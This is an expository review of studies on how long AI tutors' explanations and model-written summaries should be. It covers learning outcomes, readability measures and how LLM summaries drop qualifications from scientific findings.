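### What learning research predicts

Cognitive load theory suggests that long explanations can hinder students, partly because of the redundancy effect. Material that repeats what learners already have in front of them takes up working memory without teaching them anything. Chandler and Sweller demonstrated this in *Cognitive Load Theory and the Format of Instruction* (1991). In one of their experiments, people who studied a diagram of blood flowing through the heart, lungs and body learned more than people who studied the same diagram with text describing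 the flow.

In the expertise reversal effect, detail that helps beginners hinders experts. In *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (1998), Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller found that inexperienced electrical trainees learned more from circuit diagrams with explanatory text, while more experienced trainees did better with the diagrams alone. Experts still have to read an explanation they don't need and match it to what they already know. A chatbot often can't tell whether a beginner or an expert is asking.

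*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that experts' brief explanations of a problem-solving strategy, focused on the main decision rule, helped learners who had started out stronger. Wordier, better-organised explanations from a language model gave no advantage over learning alone, although model judges had rated them highly. These were exploratory comparisons of subgroups, and the explanations differed in content as well as length.

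### What happened after 1,718 moments of confusion?

The most direct evidence on the length of a tutor's answers comes from Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*. They analysed chat logs from an undergraduate course on artificial intelligence, where students used GPT-4o mini for help with seven programming assignments. Another model, Gemma 4, labelled every message and marked students as confused if they repeated or rephrased a question, or made the same error again, after the tutor had answered.

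This gave 1,718 moments of confusion from 152 students. For each one, the researchers recorded the length and content of the tutor's next answer and checked how the student replied. The student was confused again in 25.8% of replies, showed signs of understanding in 11.7%, and showed neither in the rest.

The table gives the factor by which each feature of an answer multiplied the odds of the two outcomes, with 95% confidence intervals:

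| Feature of the answer | Understanding | Renewed confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra 100 words | 0.80 (0.72–0.89) | 1.10 (1.03–1.19) |
| A concrete example, comparison or analogy | 2.08 (1.23–3.51) | 0.52 (0.27–1.00) |
| Encouragement or sympathy | 1.03 (0.63–1.67) | 1.16 (0.81–1.68) |

If p is the probability of an outcome, its odds are p / (1 − p). The 11.7% probability of understanding therefore means odds of 0.117 / 0.883, or about 0.133. With an extra 100 words, the odds were 0.80 times as high, or about 0.106, which is a probability of 0.106 / 1.106, or about 9.6%. By the same calculation, 100 more words went with a rise in renewed confusion from 25.8% to about 27.7%.

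Those are small changes, but the answers varied a lot in length. Between the quarter of cases with the shortest answers and the quarter with the longest, the share of students who showed understanding fell from 16.2% to 6.1%, and the share who were confused again rose from 20.8% to 30.1%.

A concrete example or analogy roughly doubled the odds of understanding, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Only 90 of the answers contained one, and students showed understanding after 19 of them, so this result rests on few cases. Encouragement had no detectable association with either outcome, though it could still affect how long students persist.

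### Do long answers confuse students, or do confused students get long answers?

A student whose whole program has stopped working will probably get a longer reply than one who has misread a definition, and will probably stay confused for longer whatever the reply. Sharmin and colleagues didn't assign answer length at random or adjust for how hard or persistent the original problem was, so the difficulty of the questions could account for much of the association.

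The measure of understanding also has problems. Students counted as understanding if they said something like "got it" or if they moved to a new topic without sounding confused, and some of those who moved on had presumably given up. This can't easily explain the result for length, because students giving up after long answers would have made long answers look better.

The same rule could also explain some of it in another way. A long answer contains more to ask about, and a student who understood it and then asked about one of its details would still be on the same topic, so might not count as understanding. Only students who stayed on topic could count as confused, so anything that keeps people on a topic tends to affect both outcomes. Gemma also agreed least with human coders on whether a student had changed topic, scoring 0.65 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The analysis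 leaves out another 194 moments of confusion after which the student sent no more messages, and some of those students may have left because they understood.

The study also compares long answers with longer ones. The average answer was 442 words, and if the lengths were spread fairly evenly around that average, only a quarter were shorter than about 350 words. That cutoff is more than twice the length of the longest response in Friedman and colleagues' experiment on medium-length answers. The association is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a tutor replied in three sentences.

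### Does an explanation teach more than the bare answer?

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, varied what learners received after each attempt at a problem. They recruited 400 adults who couldn't yet turn a description of a fence into an equation. In one of the three practice problems, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing to enclose a rectangular yard with sides x and y, except for a 10-foot gate. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

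The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What people received |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | Their own equation, the correct one and whether they matched |
| General explanation | The same, with a prepared explanation and a labelled diagram |
| Personal explanation | The same again, with two or three sentences from a model on the person's own error |
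| Socratic tutoring | A chat in which a model withheld the answer and asked guiding questions |

People who saw either kind of explanation didn't reliably do better on the test that followed than people who saw only the correct answer, though the researchers had predicted that explanations would help. With about 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, the result shows that adding accurate, relevant text to an answer doesn't necessarily add much learning, even for the beginners who should need it most.

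People given Socratic tutoring corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation. On test questions like the ones they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who read explanations, enough to move someone from the middle of the explanation groups to about the 59th percentile. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit here, so this prediction was also wrong.

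The Socratic sessions took nearly twice as long, however. The experiment doesn't show who would have learned more if the other groups had spent that time on more practice problems. It does suggest that total length is the wrong thing to minimise in tutoring, because the Socratic group spent much of the extra time working on the problem.

Full explanations can still be much better than no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) tested worked solutions to mathematics problems on 274 people. Those given ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given none. This doesn't conflict with Asher's result, because even Asher's shortest feedback included the correct answer. A comparison with no help can't show whether a shorter explanation would have taught just as much.

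### What happens when a tutor gives the whole solution?

A full solution is over-explanation for a student who is practising, even if it is all true, because the student needs only enough help to take the next step. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of full solutions on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school.

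In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes, some could also use GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some could also use GPT Tutor, which gave hints.

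These are the average scores for the textbook classes, with the estimated effect of each tutor added:

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor, which gave hints, more than doubled practice scores, but its pupils did only about as well in the exam as those who used textbooks.

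An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives evidence on why GPT Base harmed learning. The pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it that question. But pupils didn't do detectably worse in the exam on problems where GPT Base tended to use faulty reasoning. If they had been studying its solutions, they should have learned some of the faulty methods. Bastani and colleagues conclude that many were just copying.

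GPT Tutor was instructed to give "as little information as possible" at first, but also to ask what the pupil had done so far before helping and never to reveal the full solution. Unlike GPT Base, it also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The trial can't show how much any one of these differences contributed.

Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because a very short reply may do the most harm. One practice problem asked for the line through a given point parallel to another line. Giving the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, takes one line and leaves the pupil nothing to do. GPT Tutor, which was more helpful than GPT Base, also had longer conversations. Pupils sent it more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with it.

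The pupils also misjudged the effect. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results. Asking students whether an explanation helped therefore can't replace testing them.

### Trials of brief and step-by-step tutors

KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a tutor built by Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, and colleagues. They tested it in autumn 2023 with fewer than 200 students. The researchers told the tutor to write no more than a few sentences at a time, because ChatGPT tended to be "long-winded" and they wanted to avoid overloading students. They also told it to give away only one step per message and encourage students to try each step themselves.

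Each student learned about surface tension and fluid flow, one with the tutor in their dorm and the other in class, in random order. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, as measured by tests before and after each lesson, and took less time. The class was a demanding comparison because Kestin teaches through group problem-solving rather than lectures.

However, the trial compared a tutor that gave short replies with a class, not with a tutor that gave longer ones. The tutor also had the correct solutions and Kestin's teaching notes, and students used it under supervision over Zoom. Any of these could have contributed, so the trial shows that a tutor with short replies can teach well, but not that it taught well because the replies were short.

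Help can also be too brief. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. According to Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, the trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15, and human tutors approved or edited each of the model's messages. More than 90% of students corrected their mistake after a conversation with a human or AI tutor, compared with 64.5% after a fixed hint.

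The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the fixed-hint figure includes students who had cancelled a tutoring conversation. Even so, a single hint seems to have left many students stuck. In a conversation, a tutor can start with a small hint and add more if it isn't enough, which GPT Tutor was also instructed to do.

Step-by-step help that students have to request does nothing for those who don't ask. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. The median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Standardised test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the same as the gain from practice on Khan Academy without generative AI. Asher's own Socratic tutor stepped in without being asked, which may partly explain why it worked better.

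### Guessing what the student got wrong

A tutor can settle too early on one explanation of a student's mistake, just as a chatbot can settle too early on one meaning of a question. Suppose a student writes 2x + 2y = 490 for the dog daycare's yard. The correct total is 510, because the sides include the 10-foot gate as well as the 500 feet of fencing. The student may have thought that the gate uses up fencing, in which case they need help with the fence. Or they may have written 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 and moved the 10 across the equals sign without changing its sign, in which case they need help with algebra.

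A tutor that immediately explains gates may well address the wrong problem. This is premature resolution, and the tutor could avoid it by asking "How did you get 490?" *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) treats a wrong answer in algebra as similarly ambiguous evidence and proposes choosing follow-up problems that students with different misconceptions would answer differently. Its classroom study is only planned, so it is not yet known whether students learn more this way.

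The same difficulty applied to the personal explanations in Asher's experiment, since the model was given only the student's equation and had to infer the cause of the error. A few wrong inferences could help explain why these explanations did no better than the general one. Or people who have just made a mistake may be able to find what they need in a general explanation. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

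Tutoring chatbots in real use often overload students. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 conversations between users, mostly students, and 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up for them. Using a model judge calibrated against human coders, the researchers found that the chatbots gave too much information or too many questions at once in 37.1% of conversations. They note that giving the full solution at once often occurred together with teaching before finding out what the student knew.

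They then added instructions telling the chatbots, among other things, to keep their replies and questions manageable. In a trial with 200 college students, the average number of targeted faults per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49, and overload improved the most. These faults were counted in the chatbots' text, and the trial didn't test whether the students learned more.

Liu and colleagues also count the opposite fault, which is asking guiding questions about a definition the student only needs to look up. Withholding an answer makes sense when finding it is the exercise, but a student who has forgotten what "parallel" means gains nothing from guessing.

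### Which tutors do teachers consider concise?

In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that teachers considered AI tutors less wordy than human ones. The researchers showed 35 people with teaching experience pairs of conversations about primary-school word problems. The raters didn't know that a human had tutored in one conversation of each pair and a GPT-4-based system in the other. Five people judged each of the 210 pairs.

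The five raters judged the AI tutor slightly more concise than the human. On average, their judgments were equivalent to about 2.8 raters choosing the AI and 2.2 choosing the human. Agreement among the raters was low, at 0.11 on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The AI's conversation had more messages in 135 pairs, and the human's had more in 68. When the AI's conversation was shorter, raters chose it as more concise 74% of the time. They chose the human's only 40% of the time when it was shorter.

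Part of the reason is that raters saw only the first five messages of each conversation, so they couldn't know how long it lasted. The instructions also defined conciseness as making progress with the problem. Their examples of poor conciseness were a tutor who keeps asking "What is the next step?" and one who makes the student repeat a completed step, though both could write short messages. The ratings therefore measure something closer to pace than to verbosity. An AI played the student in every conversation, so there is also no human learning to compare the ratings with.

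Pace may matter to students too. The people who had Socratic tutoring in Asher's experiment spent nearly twice as long as the others, but found the session less frustrating and less burdensome.

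## What do readers gain and lose when a model shortens a text?

A summary usually has to work on its own, whereas a tutor can add another step when a student gets stuck. People often read a summary instead of the source, so they can't tell what it leaves out. Its writer has to balance coverage, length and ease of reading, because improving one usually makes another worse.

### One finding at three lengths

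Here is an invented research finding in 62 words:

> For five mornings, we gave 60 healthy adults at one clinic either two boiled eggs or a bowl of cereal. The egg group felt less hungry before lunch, by an average of 9 points out of 100. The difference was larger in older men and women, and it had disappeared by the fifth morning. We did not measure how much anyone ate.

These summaries have 34 words, 16 words and 3 words:

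> In a trial of 60 healthy adults at one clinic, those who ate eggs for breakfast felt slightly less hungry before lunch than those who ate cereal, but the difference disappeared within five days.

> Adults who ate eggs for breakfast felt less hungry before lunch than those who ate cereal.

> Eggs reduce hunger.

| Detail in the source | 34 words | 16 words | 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 healthy adults at one clinic | kept | only "adults" | lost |
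| Comparison with cereal | kept | kept | lost |
| How hungry people felt before lunch | kept | kept | only "hunger" |
| 9 points out of 100 | only "slightly" | lost | lost |
| No difference by the fifth morning | kept | lost | lost |
| Larger in "older men and women" | lost | lost | lost |
| Nobody measured how much people ate | lost | lost | lost |

The cut from 34 words to 16 removes the fact that the effect didn't last, which matters most to someone choosing a breakfast. The 16-word version still fairly describes the average result. "Eggs reduce hunger" is a much broader claim because it covers anyone who eats eggs, at any time.

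A denser style can keep some of these details. "60 adults, 1 site: pre-lunch hunger −9/100 (eggs v. cereal), nil by day 5; intake unmeasured" also has 16 words and keeps most of what the plain 16-word version loses. But readers have to decode it, so it is over-compressed for anyone who doesn't read trial reports.

The source is also ambiguous, because "older men and women" could mean either older people of both sexes or older men and women of any age. A summary that reads "especially in older people" gives only the first meaning, with no sign that there was a second. This premature resolution is harder to detect here than in a chat because the unclear wording is in a document the reader may never open. A careful summarizer would quote the original phrase or mention that it is unclear.

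How far can a text shrink before it stops being useful? Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose a formula for the value of a summary of length L:

V(L) = R(L) · U(L) / C(L)

Shortening a text affects how much of the source readers can reconstruct, how much attention reading takes, and whether readers can act on the text. Their ability to act on it stays nearly intact as long as the summary includes the conditions under which its claims hold, then drops sharply below some length.

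Suppose the formula divides by the number of words, and a reader can reconstruct 70% of the egg finding from the 34-word summary and 10% from the three-word one. Without U, their values are 0.7/34, or about 0.02, and 0.1/3, or about 0.03, so the three-word summary scores higher. If U is 0 for the three-word summary, its value is 0. The formula is illustrative and not based on measurements, but it shows why a score that rewards only brevity and coverage per word can be higher for a useless summary.

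L* depends on the reader's purpose. "Eggs reduce hunger" is enough for a researcher deciding whether to open the paper, but a dietitian writing advice needs to know that the effect faded. Spitale and Germani worry most about a summary that someone makes to decide whether to read a paper, saves, and later uses to write advice. They present this as a prediction because nobody has yet followed AI summaries from one use to the next.

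### Are model-written summaries easier to read?

Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, compared very short summaries written by models with ones written by researchers. Some scientific review articles include a bibliography with a comment of about a sentence on each important paper. Lyu and Ke collected 35,626 of these comments, mostly from biology and medicine, and matched each with the paper's abstract. They gave five open models five of these pairs as examples, then asked them to summarise the other 35,621 abstracts at about the same length as the human comments.

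They scored every text with seven readability formulas. The table has the averages for two of them, and higher scores mean harder text:

| | Words | Words per sentence | Flesch–Kincaid | Dale–Chall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 25 | 22.2 | 15.3 | 13.05 |
| Original abstracts | 192 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 13.65 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 33.2 | 18.1 | 13.54 |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 28.3 | 19.2 | 14.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 26.2 | 19.7 | 14.94 |
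| Qwen3 | 153 | 24.6 | 22.9 | 15.94 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 37.9 | 23.8 | 15.77 |

All five models' summaries scored as harder than the human ones on every formula. They also scored as harder than the abstracts they were meant to simplify, except that Llama 4 did slightly better than the abstracts on Dale–Chall. Only Gemma 3 came close to the requested length. (A small number of extremely long outputs inflate the averages for Qwen3 and Llama 4.)

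The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

Grade = 0.39 · (words / sentences) + 11.8 · (syllables / words) − 15.59

The plain 16-word egg summary has 22 syllables and scores 6.9. "Eggs reduce hunger" has five syllables and scores 5.2. The false statement "Eggs increase hunger" also scores 5.2, as would the same three words in any order. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so its score doesn't show whether a text is accurate, complete or even grammatical.

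The readability grade is also unreliable for a single short summary. Replacing a one-syllable word with a six-syllable one raises the grade by 2.4 in a 25-word summary, but by only 0.3 in a 192-word abstract. Averages over 35,621 summaries are much steadier and can show why the texts score badly. Sentence length accounts for about six grades of the 8.5-grade gap between gpt-oss and the human writers. DeepSeek-R1's sentences are about as long as those in the abstracts, so nearly all of its extra 3.5 grades must come from longer words.

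Lyu and Ke suspect that the models rely too much on specialist jargon, while researchers think more about their audience. Lyu and Ke may be right, but their prompt asked the models to act as an "expert scientific assistant" and didn't ask for plain language. The human writers may also have read the whole papers. No readers took part, so the study didn't test their preferences, comprehension or later performance. The reading-time study of news rewrites did draw on eye-tracking recordings.

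### How often do the qualifications disappear?

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a word such as "some" or "many", put a finding in the present tense, or recommended an action, so "Eggs reduce hunger" counts as generalised.

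In one example, researchers reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarized this by describing the drug as an effective and safe treatment for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo comparison, the 26-week period and the finding that the drug had no effect on body mass index.

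The researchers tried three prompts: a simple request for a summary, one that told the model to work step by step, and one that told it not to introduce inaccuracies. These are the numbers of summaries with a generalised conclusion, out of 100 medical abstracts. Only 20 of the original abstracts had one.

| | Simple request | Step by step | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
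| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in three of these four models. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may have encouraged it, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it. They tested only one wording, so another might work better. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0, which makes a model's choice of words less random, cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

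Human experts generalised conclusions less often than the models did. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. For example, if half the experts' summaries had generalised conclusions, 83% of the models' summaries would have them.

Some of these changes are harmless, since the researchers counted broader wording as a generalisation without judging whether the evidence justified it. For example, they counted a change from "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to "does not significantly increase" them. Scientists generalise too. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, which left few where a model could add one.

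The measure also misses some serious losses. The 16-word egg summary would probably pass because it is in the past tense, even though it leaves out that the effect had disappeared by the fifth morning. The percentages may not apply to current models, since the ones tested date from early 2025 or before.

### Do readers notice a missing qualification?

A second study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested how people interpret such sentences. It used 18 research conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", each written in three forms: an unqualified present-tense claim, a past-tense claim, and a hedged claim with "might" or "the study suggests". Each of 432 people saw every conclusion in one of these forms. They rated how widely it applied, from only the people studied to all people, and how credible it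 was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave ratings.

On the five-point scale, the past-tense versions were rated 0.36 points less widely applicable than the unqualified ones, and the hedged versions were rated 0.30 points less. These averages include the models' ratings. The past tense raised credibility slightly (by 0.05), while hedging lowered it by 0.14. A model could therefore keep "reduced" rather than change it to "reduce" without making its summary longer or less believable.

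Laypeople read the unqualified claims 0.32 points more broadly than psychologists did and 0.48 points more broadly than biomedical researchers did. Switching the claims to the past tense lowered the psychologists' ratings by almost half a point more than the laypeople's. Readers without research training may need more than a change of tense, such as an explicit statement that a trial included only 60 people.

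These ratings measure interpretation, which is close to comprehension, but there was no correct answer to score them against. Some participants may have been rating how broad a sentence sounded instead of what they believed. Peters and colleagues think this is unlikely to fully explain the results, because the wording affected credibility differently.

The researchers also asked which wording would best report a typical positive finding. Among people, 6% chose the unqualified claim and 64% chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified claim 52% of the time, in some cases because it would be "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". This preference may help explain why models drop qualifications, though a questionnaire answer doesn't show what causes a summary's wording.

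### Which summaries do people prefer?

In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people who knew machine learning compared three abstracts of the same paper: the authors' original, the original edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the full paper. People chose the edited abstract 45% of the time, and each of the others 27% or 28% of the time.

That preference came from the half of the participants who knew how each abstract had been written. They chose the edited one 55% of the time. Those who didn't know showed no significant preference among the three, so people may have liked the idea of a human and a model working together more than the resulting text.

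Readers complained in five comments that the fully generated abstracts had too much detail, and in 22 that technical vocabulary covered up a lack of substance, such as missing results. When readers knew who had written each abstract, they rated the originals highest for appropriate length (1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2) and the edited ones lowest (0.77), although this difference could be due to chance.

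Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, separated the qualities that an overall preference combines. They collected human summaries of Chinese novels, research papers, news stories, recorded talks and European laws, and had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, summarise the same 1,820 sources. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing where it came from.

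The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4's and Claude's on coherence. Conciseness scores were nearly equal. In a subset of 120 sources, the average difference in conciseness between the human summaries and the models' ranged from −0.10 to +0.07, depending on the type of text, while the human summaries led by 0.34 to 0.45 on informativeness.

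People rated the models' summaries about as concise as the human ones, even though the models' summaries were less informative and longer relative to their sources. Fluent prose may make a text seem shorter than it is, which is a reason to measure length as well as ask readers about it.

When Liu and colleagues paid people to write new summaries, the human lead in informativeness grew for all five types of text, so the result isn't just an effect of models having seen the published human summaries in training. They also found that the human summaries had more complex sentences and more varied vocabulary than the models' summaries. Models wrote the harder text in Lyu and Ke's comparison, but this finding makes it unlikely that they always do.

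Researchers have also tried to make summaries denser. In 2023, Adams and colleagues introduced chain-of-density prompting, in which GPT-4 repeatedly rewrites a summary to fit in more names and other specific items without making it longer. According to Liu and colleagues, people judged the results comparable to human-written summaries. A denser summary covers more in the same space, but each added item leaves less room to explain the others.

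Spitale and Germani cite an experiment in which ten physicians compared clinical summaries by experts with those of the best specially adapted models, and judged the models' summaries equivalent in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Physicians can supply much of the context missing from a clinical note, which a newspaper reader can't do for a drug trial. But all these studies measured people's judgments of the texts, and a reader who prefers a summary hasn't necessarily understood or remembered more of it.

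### What do people learn from a summary instead of the sources?

Researchers can test comprehension by asking readers about the facts. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to compare AI-generated and human-written summaries of historical events. But if the questions cover only what is in the summary, a recall test won't show what readers missed because the summary left it out. For example, someone who had read "Eggs reduce hunger" could remember it perfectly and never learn that the effect disappeared.

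Melumad and Yun studied what people could do with their knowledge after learning about a topic from either a model's summary or an ordinary web search. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports their seven experiments with 10,462 people. In the first, which PsyPost describes, 1,104 people prepared gardening advice for an imaginary friend.

People who used model summaries to research and write advice reported learning less deeply. According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 readers who didn't know how the writers had done their research found this advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

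The participants' advice measures later task performance, so it is stronger evidence than a preference survey. But raters judged how good the advice seemed, and no one had to use it to grow plants. Participants were also paid regardless of the quality of their advice, so people with a real garden might put more effort into either method.

The experiments compare two ways of learning that differ in more than length. Someone who searches the web also chooses which pages to open, compares them and works out how they fit together. Melumad and Yun think this active work produces deeper knowledge, and they report that the difference in depth remained even when the core facts were the same. If they are right, a longer summary wouldn't necessarily help, because the model would still have combined the sources for the reader.

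*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment in which people who did research with ChatGPT reported a lower cognitive load than people who used a search engine, but the search group seemed to engage more deeply with the material. A lower load helps readers when it comes from cutting padding, but people learn partly through the effort of reading sources.

Spitale and Germani reasonably object to such comparisons because many people who read a summary would otherwise have read nothing, and even an overstated summary may be better than that. Neither the comparison with web search nor the one with expert summaries tests this. A fair test would need a group that received no information.

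Spitale and Germani argue that a summary with links to its sources can be compressed further before it becomes unusable, because the reader can recover what it leaves out. But readers may not try. When Melumad and Yun's participants received a summary with links, they still ended up with shallower knowledge, and Melumad writes that they "weren't motivated to dig deeper into the original sources". Readers who do open a link may not find support for the claim. Spitale and Germani cite a test of 14 models that search the web and write reports, in which more than 94% of the links worked but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences that cited them.
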